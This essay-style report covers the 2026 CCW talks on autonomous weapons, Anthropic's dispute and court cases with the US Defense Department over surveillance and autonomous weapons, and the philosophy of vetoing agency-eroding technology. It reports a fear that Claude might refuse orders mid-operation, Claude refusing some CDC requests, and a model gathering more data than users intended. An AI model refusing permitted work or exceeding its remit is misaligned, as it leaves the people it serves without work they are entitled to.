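The parties to the CCW held their five-yearly review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups asked for a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol within a year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama also proposed negotiations. Around 100 countries supported binding rules on a short timetable, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations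 agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

The countries that opposed limits on autonomous weapons were mostly those that make them. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, citing The Guardian, reports that some governments argued that the existing laws of war are sufficient. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* notes that President Trump's 2025 security strategy promises American dominance in autonomous weapons. Even governments that favour limits fear that a less scrupulous enemy would exploit those limits. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called this a "prisoner's dilemma", according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements*.

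Opposition extended beyond those three countries. The Guardian reported that Britain, France and Germany were among several others that preferred a non-binding agreement, but also that European states expressed support for a new protocol or openness to one. It listed China among the countries willing to accept a protocol.

In September, American and Russian delegates had already spent about 15 hours editing the draft and removed a requirement that a human check targets identified by AI before a strike, according to РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень*. That requirement would have answered the objection that no human decides whether to strike.

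*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the rest of the text weakened on the final night. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

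A group of government experts now has until 2028 to draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding agreement was still possible, Anews reported. But the mandate does not commit countries to banning anything.

The CCW takes decisions by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block an agreement. As an illustration, if each party independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, all of them would accept it only about 28% of the time (0.99¹²⁸), though countries don't decide independently in practice. The rule also favours opponents of regulation, because they can keep their weapons for as long as talks fail. Talks at a previous review conference failed in 2021 after opposition from Russia and the United States, according to Amnesty International UK. The CCW has not banned a new kind of weapon since blinding lasers.

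An advantage of consensus is that the countries most likely to build a weapon have to accept the rule. Supporters of a treaty could instead negotiate among themselves or through the UN General Assembly, which can decide by majority vote. In October 2026, 163 states in one of its committees backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Governments went outside the CCW to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty, because they wanted the option of using mines against a Russian invasion.

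## Anthropic's refusal to allow mass domestic surveillance

In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It could do this without anyone else's consent, whereas governments in Geneva could not agree to ban any autonomous weapon. The department stopped using Claude and turned to other suppliers. Anthropic kept its own product out of both uses, but it could not stop the government from trying them with another company's model. Its objection to surveillance, unlike its objection to autonomous weapons, would apply even to a perfect model.

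### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic and three competitors, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026).

Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave other customers. By January 2026 those terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, notes that these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

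In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent the winter exchanging draft terms with Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

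Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had other suppliers who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. On 26 February, Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

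### The reasons for the two exceptions

Anthropic said that today's models are not "reliable enough to be used in fully autonomous weapons" and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. This danger comes from the models failing, so a sufficiently reliable model would remove it. Anthropic did not adopt Asaro's view that only a human may decide to kill.

Anthropic said that monitoring Americans en masse "constitutes a violation of fundamental rights". Using a model that made no mistakes would violate those rights more thoroughly. Amodei also told the department that AI enables forms of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". In 2021, for example, the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator that it bought phone-location data from brokers and did not think it needed a warrant to search Americans' records. Such purchases matter less when people have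 to read the data, but capable software would remove that limit. If an analyst needed ten minutes per person, reviewing all of the roughly 260 million American adults would take about 43 million hours, or a year's work for more than 21,000 people.

Anthropic was worried about surveillance that might be legal because Congress had never considered it, so the two sides could not settle the matter by pointing to the law. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in weapons that operate without human involvement. A contract for "all lawful uses" would already exclude illegal surveillance, but it might still allow the kind Anthropic was worried about.

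In private, however, Amodei gave a second reason for the surveillance exception. He warned that Claude might collect "more information about U.S. persons than the user intended", a fault that engineers could fix. He said the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave. He may have thought the department would accept a technical objection more readily than a moral one.

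It is also unclear whether the exceptions were non-negotiable. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told the department at a December meeting that it could phone for permission to cross one of the red lines. If he is right, and if they meant the surveillance one, Anthropic was prepared to judge some cases individually. The exception is also narrower than its justification, because it protects only Americans, and foreigners presumably have fundamental rights too.

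### The orders of 27 February

At 3:47 p.m., before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He announced that he was having it designated a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

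The department issued the designation on 3 March under two laws that let officials exclude suppliers whose products could compromise sensitive systems. Officials normally reserve the label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites CNBC reporting that the military kept using Claude in its war with Iran after the talks collapsed.

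On 9 March Anthropic filed a lawsuit against each designation. Lin suspended one designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders, on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the other on 8 April.

### The government's case

The government argued first that a supplier should not decide what an elected government may lawfully do. According to MeriTalk, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that authority over the military belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Voters can replace a president, and Congress can change the law on surveillance, but the public has no say in who runs Anthropic. If every supplier could add its own restrictions, the military's powers would depend on the opinions of the companies that made the best software. People who like Anthropic's restrictions might object if another supplier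 refused to help defend a particular ally.

The government's second argument was that an AI model is less reliable than a weapon such as a rifle, which can jam but can't refuse an order. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The department feared that soldiers could die if the model refused to cooperate during a battle. Anthropic trains Claude, and nobody can fully inspect the trained model, so the department would be relying on a company that openly disagreed with it.

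In November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk because its terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two exceptions in Lin's account of the negotiations.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic agreed that the department makes military decisions, and claimed only the right to limit what it sold. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier. Hegseth himself said that the department could go elsewhere, so Anthropic's refusal to sell for one purpose gave it no veto over the department. The restrictions were already in force when the department gave Anthropic top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

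Anthropic also responded to concerns about its reliability. The CDC had been using the commercial version of Claude instead of the government one, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. The department tests every new version of a model before installing it, and Anthropic cannot alter the model or switch it off after that. Amodei had confirmed before the orders that Anthropic did not object to the operation its executive had asked about.

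Testing cannot rule out a refusal in an unforeseen situation, so the department could reasonably prefer another supplier. But that risk doesn't justify forbidding a defence contractor to use Claude for unrelated work. The democratic argument also supports the department's freedom to choose its suppliers, but an elected government's right to make policy does not oblige every company to help carry it out.

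### What the courts decided

On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The first law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Judge Lin held that this law deals with covert acts, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that they had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic. Lin left the department free to choose another supplier.

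On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and read ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, and held that the law does not require malicious intent. They rejected the free-speech claim because, in their view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for what the company said.

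The second law covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" must also involve malice, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson agreed in dissent that the law requires malicious intent. The majority's reading could cover any company that updates its software, since such a company could in theory manipulate it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection would also be a supply-chain risk. The majority's deference makes more sense for judgements about danger than for judgements about how far Congress meant the law to extend.

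The rulings on the two designations can both stand because the laws are worded differently. But the courts disagreed about the government's motive. Lin saw retaliation for speech, while the D.C. Circuit saw a failed negotiation.

Neither court decided whether mass surveillance with AI would be lawful, or whether Claude is reliable enough to control weapons. Guariglia (2026) points out in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that Lin also left open whether a company's choices about how customers may use its technology are themselves protected speech. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so neither court had to decide whether he could have forced Anthropic to supply an unrestricted model.

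After the September ruling, a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in late November.

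### What other suppliers accepted

By 1 May the department had agreements to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems, according to the Congressional Research Service. Hegseth's January order required an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so these companies presumably accepted one.

OpenAI also reached an agreement with the department. In July it said its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By that description, OpenAI asked for at least as much as Anthropic did. Its limits would be compatible with Hegseth's order if they prohibit only what the law already forbids. If they go further, the department gave OpenAI what it had refused Anthropic.

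Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater", but he was criticising a competitor that had just won the contract. A good test of that contract would be who decides what counts as mass surveillance, because the limit may add little to existing law if the department's lawyers decide.

### What one supplier's refusal achieves

One willing supplier can defeat a refusal in this market, just as one country could block a ban in Geneva. If each of eight suppliers independently had a 90% chance of refusing, all eight would refuse only about 43% of the time (0.9⁸). In practice their decisions are not independent, because suppliers watch each other and each refusal makes the contract more valuable to the remaining companies. The department had agreements with eight companies within nine weeks of the February orders.

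A refusal can still reduce harm if the refused model is better than the alternatives, because the buyer has to conduct surveillance with a less capable one. This effect shrinks as competitors catch up.

Anthropic's refusal also turned an obscure contract term into a public issue. The day after the orders, Claude was the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store, and some ChatGPT users reportedly uninstalled the app over OpenAI's deal with the department. Customers' anger may have encouraged OpenAI to publish its limits, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

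Anthropic kept its two exceptions despite heavy pressure, in the same month it dropped its pledge to pause training. It told the court that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, mainly because other companies might stop dealing with it. The contract was worth at most about $100 million a year, less than 1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in February. That revenue had more than tripled by May. A small company that depended on military work might not have survived the same treatment.

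The punishment may therefore deter other companies from setting limits. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which 17 former officials argue that no company can keep a promise of safe development "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation".

Suppliers' ability to refuse is valuable even if a buyer can usually find another supplier. Heyns worried about weapons that would obey orders soldiers might refuse, and surveillance raises a similar problem. A government that needs 21,000 analysts to watch its citizens has to worry that some will object or, like Edward Snowden, talk to the press. If software does the work, the companies that make it are among the few outsiders still able to say no. But these few companies are unelected and compete for the same contracts.

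A law against mass surveillance with AI would address the government's complaint about unelected executives, and it would bind every supplier as well as the department. The Congressional Research Service lists legislation on sensitive uses such as public surveillance among Congress's options. OpenAI supports legislation on the riskiest military uses and says companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone". But a law would depend on the government to restrain itself, and parts of Total Information Awareness reportedly continued after Congress's ban. Suppliers' refusals could therefore be useful even if Congress passed such a law.

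## Can a harm to human agency be beyond outweighing?

Anthropic called mass surveillance of Americans a violation of fundamental rights, but it did not say whether a large enough benefit could justify the surveillance. A general argument for a veto has to show that no benefit could justify the harm. The best available argument gives good reasons to refuse some technologies before anyone releases them, but it doesn't show that their harm can never be outweighed. Its hardest problem is that nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will do the harm. A veto can still be sensible when the people who would otherwise decide are likely to judge badly.

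### The argument, step by step

The case for a veto can be reconstructed in four steps:

1. A technology that erodes agency does more harm as its quality rises.
2. The harm damages the capacities people need to notice it, contest it and reverse it.
3. So neither better engineering nor later correction will remove the harm.
4. People must refuse in advance any technology whose harm neither can remove, whatever its benefits.

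Step 1 is true of a camera network that recognises more passers-by each year. But if the owners of a technology are willing to give up its original purpose, engineers can change the job it does. For example, a city could restrict its cameras to counting pedestrians, and a more accurate counter would not threaten anybody's agency.

Step 2 fits perfect manipulation best, since people do not complain about an influence they cannot detect. Under surveillance, people can still notice the harm, but objecting is riskier. Their remaining ability to object varies, since the Budapest march went ahead while protests in China became less likely.

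Public pressure has often helped get harmful AI systems withdrawn. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) examines 91 abandoned AI systems from a public incident database. Owners had dropped 85% of them after deployment, and pressure from users, campaigners, journalists and others contributed in about half of the cases. But the database depends on public reports, so it would miss a system that nobody noticed or dared to criticise, and the 91 cases are less than 5% of its 2,109 entries. The study also left out withdrawals that did not last. Malta, for example, stopped a video surveillance programme called Safe City but years later appointed a new board to oversee it.

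Step 3 follows only if the damage reaches nearly everyone who could correct it. A chatbot that manipulates a million customers leaves the regulator's judgement intact, and the regulator can test the chatbot without relying on those customers. The step is more convincing when the people with the power to correct a harm benefit from it. A government that uses cameras to suppress its opponents is unlikely to switch them off, and its opponents may be too frightened to force it to.

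Step 4 is the weakest, because a large enough benefit can outweigh even a permanent harm. Surgeons amputate legs to save lives, and governments flood valleys to build reservoirs. Permanence is a reason to demand larger benefits and better evidence. A defender could reply that agency is special because people use it to judge everything else, so their approval after losing some of it is poor evidence that the loss was worthwhile. But people can weigh the loss beforehand, while their judgement is sound, and they might accept some loss of agency to stop a deadly epidemic. Step 4 therefore needs another reason why no benefit could be large enough.

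### Philosophical grounds for a veto

Robert Nozick offered one such reason in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He treated rights as "side constraints", which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of minimising rights violations. On this view, no one may violate one person's rights to prevent five similar violations. He argued that people lead separate lives, so when one person suffers for the benefit of others, no single person both suffers the loss and enjoys the gain. If freedom from constant identification is a right of this kind, police may not scan a million innocent people to catch a murderer.

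Nozick's views only partly support a veto, though. In a footnote, he left open whether a constraint might give way to avert a catastrophe. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, thinks this nearly retracts Nozick's absolutism. Nozick also believed that a free society would let people sell themselves into slavery, so he is unlikely to have stopped them from hiring an irresistible persuader.

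John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), gave basic liberties such as freedom of thought "lexical" priority over economic gains. The term refers to dictionary order, in which the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Under this rule, a reasonably well-off society may not trade basic liberties for more wealth, but it may limit one liberty to protect liberty overall. This would rule out face recognition that only made shops more profitable. But police who say cameras protect people from assault are also claiming to protect a liberty, so someone would still have to weigh one liberty against another.

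John Stuart Mill would let adults take most risks with their own lives, but in *On Liberty* (1859) he opposed enforcing a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery. We normally respect a person's choice because we respect his liberty, and this choice would end that liberty. By the same reasoning, clicking "I agree" could not justify a service that users could never leave. Mill's exception covers only a complete and permanent surrender of liberty, which is far more than a lonely woman loses when a companion chatbot keeps her talking for an extra hour.

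In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Hans Jonas argued that nobody may gamble with the existence or essential nature of humanity as a whole. He accepted that a statesman may risk his country's future to escape a greater evil, but not that anyone may stake all of humanity on the hope of progress. Jonas thought that people's capacity for responsibility was part of what must survive, so his rule would forbid a technology that might destroy it everywhere. It would not stop one city from installing cameras. If any conceivable chance of disaster counted, the rule would also forbid almost any powerful technology.

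The social critic Ivan Illich thought the danger came from growth. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), he described two thresholds that a tool can cross. After the first, it helps people achieve their aims, but after the second it does more harm than good and people begin to serve it. Cars gave people more freedom to travel until towns spread out to suit drivers and people without cars could no longer get around on foot. Illich called this a "radical monopoly". Face recognition could have a similar effect on people who never chose it, if shops and stations stopped accepting any other proof of identity. But Illich's argument supports limiting how far a technology spreads, and finding the second threshold requires weighing its harms against its benefits.

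### Binding oneself before temptation

A veto can be justified on practical grounds even if the harm is finite. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to untie him. The social theorist Jon Elster used this story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) to explain why a rational person might restrict his own future choices. The comparison suits manipulative technology particularly well, because the technology could impair the judgement of the people who later decide whether to keep it.

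Suppose officials receive 100 surveillance proposals. Ten would each bring a net benefit of 50 units, and the other 90 would each bring a net loss of 20. Officials who judged perfectly would gain 500 units. If they approved the ten good proposals and 30 of the bad ones, they would have a net loss of 100, which is worse than refusing everything. If they approved only 20 of the bad ones, they would have a net gain of 100. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a veto can produce better results than case-by-case judgement even though it refuses some good proposals, and that whether it does depends on how often officials err.

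Officials can also be too cautious. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* argues that regulators take the blame when they approve something harmful but get little credit when they approve something good. A veto would be unnecessary for regulators who are already too cautious. It is more useful for a police force or a company that would gain from the technology and so has a reason to overrate its benefits.

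Odysseus bound only himself, whereas a legislature also binds people who never agreed to the rule and who may know more than it did, as later researchers did about saccharin. The commitment also has to last. Anthropic made a pledge to pause training and withdrew it less than three years later.

### The problem of risk

Suppose, despite these doubts, that eroding agency is wrong whatever the benefits. Nobody knows for certain before a release whether a technology will erode agency, so an absolute prohibition has to state how likely a violation must be before it applies, and every possible answer causes trouble. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised the general problem in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), and Huemer extended it to any view on which one consideration always takes precedence over another.

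If any chance of harm is enough to rule out a technology, the rule forbids almost everything. A spreadsheet might help a dictator, and a new search engine might make its users easier to manipulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of driving a friend to the airport, which carries a small risk of killing a pedestrian.

If the rule applies only when harm to agency is certain, it forbids almost nothing. A company could always point to some small chance that its product would leave people's agency unharmed, and the product would then be judged on its benefits.

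The natural compromise is a threshold. Suppose a regulator allows a release when its chance of crossing the line is under 5%, provided the benefits are large enough. Ten companies each propose a release with a 4% chance, and all ten pass. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one crosses the line is

1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.34

So the regulator would refuse a single release with a 6% chance of disaster but allow a series with a 34% chance.

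The regulator could reply that it judges releases one at a time. But then two of the products would fail if a company combined them in one release, because the chance would be about 7.8%, and pass if it sold them separately to the same customers. Jackson and Smith made this point with two skiers, each about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can save both groups only by shooting the skiers, who may or may not know what they are doing. He believes he must never kill someone who endangers others innocently. The chance that either skier is innocent, taken alone, might be low enough for him to shoot that skier, while the chance that at least one of them is innocent is too high for him to shoot both. It would be strange if he could kill them with two separate shots but not with a single bullet that hits both.

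### Replies to the problem of risk

Supporters of an absolute rule could apply the threshold to the whole series. After one release with a 4% chance, the next could carry only about 1% before the total passed 5%. If ten companies shared the limit equally, each release could carry only about 0.5%. The tenth company might then have to abandon a fairly safe product because of the other nine companies' releases.

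Huemer shows that this works badly in criminal law. Suppose that punishing an innocent person is absolutely wrong, that the threshold is 5%, and that courts convict only when the chance of innocence is at most one in 20,000, a thousandth of the threshold. A million such convictions could still include about 50 innocent people, and the chance of at least one would be close to 100%. A limit on the total risk would therefore forbid almost any criminal justice system in a large country.

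Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, would apply the threshold to each person instead. They argue that a moral constraint can rest on what an individual is entitled to object to. Neither skier faces more than the permitted risk of wrongful death, so neither has a complaint that rules out shooting both. The same reasoning would let courts convict many defendants, as long as the chance of innocence was low enough for each.

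Huemer objects that this rule can favour a massacre. He imagines a soldier who can end a just war in either of two ways. The soldier can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or have a computer fire a missile at one of ten cities chosen at random, killing a million civilians. If the threshold is 10%, the rule forbids the shooting but permits the missile, because each civilian faces only a 10% risk.

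The individual threshold also helps least with the technologies that most worry supporters of a veto. If ten companies release products in ten different countries, each person faces a 4% risk. But if each product would reach everybody, as an irresistible persuader on the internet might, each person bears all ten risks and faces a 34% chance of harm, so the original problem returns.

Another reply limits the absolute ban to intended harm, since people usually know their own intentions. Huemer doubts that this removes the uncertainty. A pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrender could claim not to care whether the people below were innocent. If that does not excuse him, the ban has to cover harm to people he has good reason to think are innocent, which again leaves open how sure he must be. The seller of an irresistible persuader could similarly say that he only wanted sales.

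Critics also complain that any particular threshold is arbitrary, and Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, tries to justify one. He imagines a man with tickets to a big game who may have promised to help a friend paint her house that day. The man believes that keeping a promise is better than any pleasure and that breaking one is worse than missing any. If the chance that he promised is *p*, helping gives him a chance *p* of doing something better than enjoying the game with a clear conscience, while going to the game gives him a chance 1 − *p* of that enjoyment. Once *p* reaches 50%, helping is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels, so anyone who prefers better outcomes should help.

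The argument ingeniously replaces an arbitrary threshold with a derived one. But a regulator using that threshold could approve a release with a 49% chance of permanently damaging people's agency.

Other philosophers still defend absolute priorities. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that such priorities can give satisfactory guidance under risk. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, defends moral constraints with formal results about which kinds can survive the objection. Huemer's alternative is simpler, but it requires giving up the claim that the harm cannot be outweighed.

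### Letting the constraint give way

Deontological theories hold that some acts can be wrong even if they would produce the best results. Absolute versions hold that no result can justify such an act. Threshold deontology holds that the act becomes permissible when enough is at stake. The threshold is the size of the benefit, not the probability of a violation. On this view, it might be wrong for police to scan crowds for shoplifters, or even for one murderer, but permissible to scan them for someone carrying a nuclear bomb.

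Huemer's solution gives a violation a large but finite weight *W*, so an action with a probability *p* of being a violation has a weight of *pW* against it. If damage to agency has a weight of 10,000, a release with a 4% chance of causing it needs a benefit of more than 400. Ten such releases, each with a benefit of 500, would bring 5,000 units of benefit against 4,000 of expected harm, so the series is acceptable, as is each release on its own. The contradiction disappears because every risk now counts in proportion to its probability.

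Tarsney thinks calculating in this way gives up most of what made deontology distinctive. He has a point, since a large enough benefit can now justify any violation. Threshold deontologists also have to say how large a benefit is enough, which is no easier than choosing a probability. And a company that knows the rule can try to satisfy it by promising a huge benefit, such as a cure for cancer.

Lawmakers can avoid much of this difficulty by forbidding something observable. The Delaney Clause depends on the result of a cancer test, and the EU's ban on scraping facial images depends on what the software does. Officials can enforce either rule without estimating its effects on society. Lawmakers still have to estimate those effects when they decide what to forbid, and they may get them wrong. But they can weigh harms and benefits in the ordinary way, then write a rule without exceptions because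 they expect exceptions to do more harm than good. This seems the most defensible kind of veto, and it doesn't require believing that agency is infinitely valuable.

### Bans also restrict agency

The philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle in 2004 to defend people's freedom to innovate. It requires anyone who wants to restrict a technology to account for the harm the restriction would do, including the opportunities people would lose. A blind woman might want glasses that tell her which of her friends has entered the room. A smoker might want a persuader he cannot resist. A ban on either product would restrict the choices of the person it is supposed to protect.

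This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks no benefit can outweigh a loss of agency, because if a ban also takes away agency, no benefit can justify the ban either. A follower of Nozick could answer that nobody has a right to use a technology that violates other people's rights. That answer supports a ban on police scanning crowds, because the people in the crowd have not agreed to it. It gives less support to a ban on the smoker's persuader, which he chose for himself. Mill's exception for slavery would not cover him either, if he loses only his desire for cigarettes.

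More's objection therefore counts most against bans on what people do to themselves and least against bans on what powerful organisations do to others. A ban on live scanning by police, for example, limits an institution's powers without restricting private choices.

### The claim that technologies are neutral

A familiar objection is that technologies are neither good nor bad and only people's uses of them can be wrong. The same face-search software can find a missing child or a dissident, so on this view lawmakers should punish people who use it to hunt dissidents rather than restrict the software.

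The political theorist Langdon Winner challenged this view in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). His best-known example was the bridges over the parkways on Long Island, New York, which he argued the planner Robert Moses had built too low for buses in order to keep poor and black people away from a public beach. Other scholars have disputed the story, partly because buses were banned from the parkways anyway.

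Winner also claimed that some technologies require, or at least favour, particular forms of power. An atomic bomb, for example, needs a strict chain of command because it isn't safe to let whoever is nearby decide to use it. This claim matters more for gates, and it doesn't depend on the bridges. A camera network that identifies everyone gives its operator power over everyone else, even if the first operator is kind.

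Yet someone who believes technology is neutral can still accept a veto on a particular use, such as live scanning by police. The disagreement is over whether the authorities can prevent the harmful use once the technology exists. Police who need a court's permission for each search leave records that a judge can check. If police can search secretly in seconds, a rule on use may come too late, and lawmakers have more reason to act before anyone sells or installs the system.

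### The record of technological restraint

The research group AI Impacts has looked for counterexamples to the view that bans are pointless because somebody will always build a valuable technology. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others.

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases it has investigated. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, but opposition from scientists and environmental groups has blocked even small experiments. Several countries have rejected or restricted nuclear power. During the covid pandemic, researchers could have tested vaccines by deliberately infecting volunteers, which might have made the vaccines available more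 than a month sooner. Ethical concerns, which review boards enforce, kept companies from running these tests until other trials had shown that several vaccines worked.

These cases show that social norms can hold back technologies with large benefits, especially when regulators enforce them. Restrictions on nuclear power also slowed its development, because companies built fewer plants and so learned less about building them cheaply. But restraint isn't always wise. AI Impacts thinks public support for current nuclear safety rules is "gravely mistaken". Restraint can also break down easily. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on research into cooling the planet, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years.

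Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) draws on a larger collection of cases. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons known as "death dust". The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Maas has said that his collection includes about 160 candidates, many of which need much further investigation.

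Neither collection can show how often restraint succeeds. AI Impacts found its cases by brainstorming, asking around and searching related writing, then chose promising ones to study. This method finds successes but doesn't count the valuable technologies that people built anyway. If people abandoned 160 technologies, restraint would be common if they had reason to fear 200, but rare if they had reason to fear 20,000. Maas argues that the list is probably too short, because technologies that nobody built leave few records. That is plausible, but failures of restraint may also have gone unrecorded.

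It is also hard to tell why a project ended. AI Impacts says its biggest doubt is whether anyone could have captured the value they gave up. A vaccine maker might have earned little more by finishing a month earlier, even if society would have gained enormously. Maas attributes many of his cases to cost, political infighting or a belief that the technology would not work, and only a few to real concern about risks, treaties or public opinion. He suggests electric cars lost to petrol cars partly because buyers found petrol cars more masculine, but early batteries were also poor. Such cases don't show that people can refuse a technology that works well and makes money.

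Companies' own reasons for dropping AI systems support the same conclusion. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 cases that Chappidi and Singh took from public reports. But they also surveyed practitioners, who described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned and five that they thought should have been, and ethical concerns were cited in only three of those 17 cases. Development problems, such as poor data or performance, were cited in the other 14. The survey is small, but it suggests that companies drop many systems because they don't work well enough, which would not be a reason to drop a highly effective persuader.

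Still, restraint has sometimes worked. Even a temporary delay can be valuable, since it gives people time to prepare. Maas thinks restraint will be harder for AI than for many past technologies. Some of those took a long time to build and earned nothing along the way, or belonged to a single institution that could cancel them.

Even a ban that works could be dangerous, because it might require surveillance of its own. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear weapon from simple materials. In that world, a government might have to watch everybody all the time to prevent disaster. He describes a system in which each person wears a tag with cameras and microphones, though he does not recommend building one now.

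Few of the technologies discussed here would need such extreme measures. A city can inspect its police cameras and contracts to check for live face recognition. A ban on persuasive AI would be harder to enforce, because people can make small public models more persuasive, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. Authorities might have to monitor what people run on their own computers. The ban and the technology would then both erode agency, and lawmakers would have to compare the two harms.

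## How gates compare with precautionary principles and stop-rules

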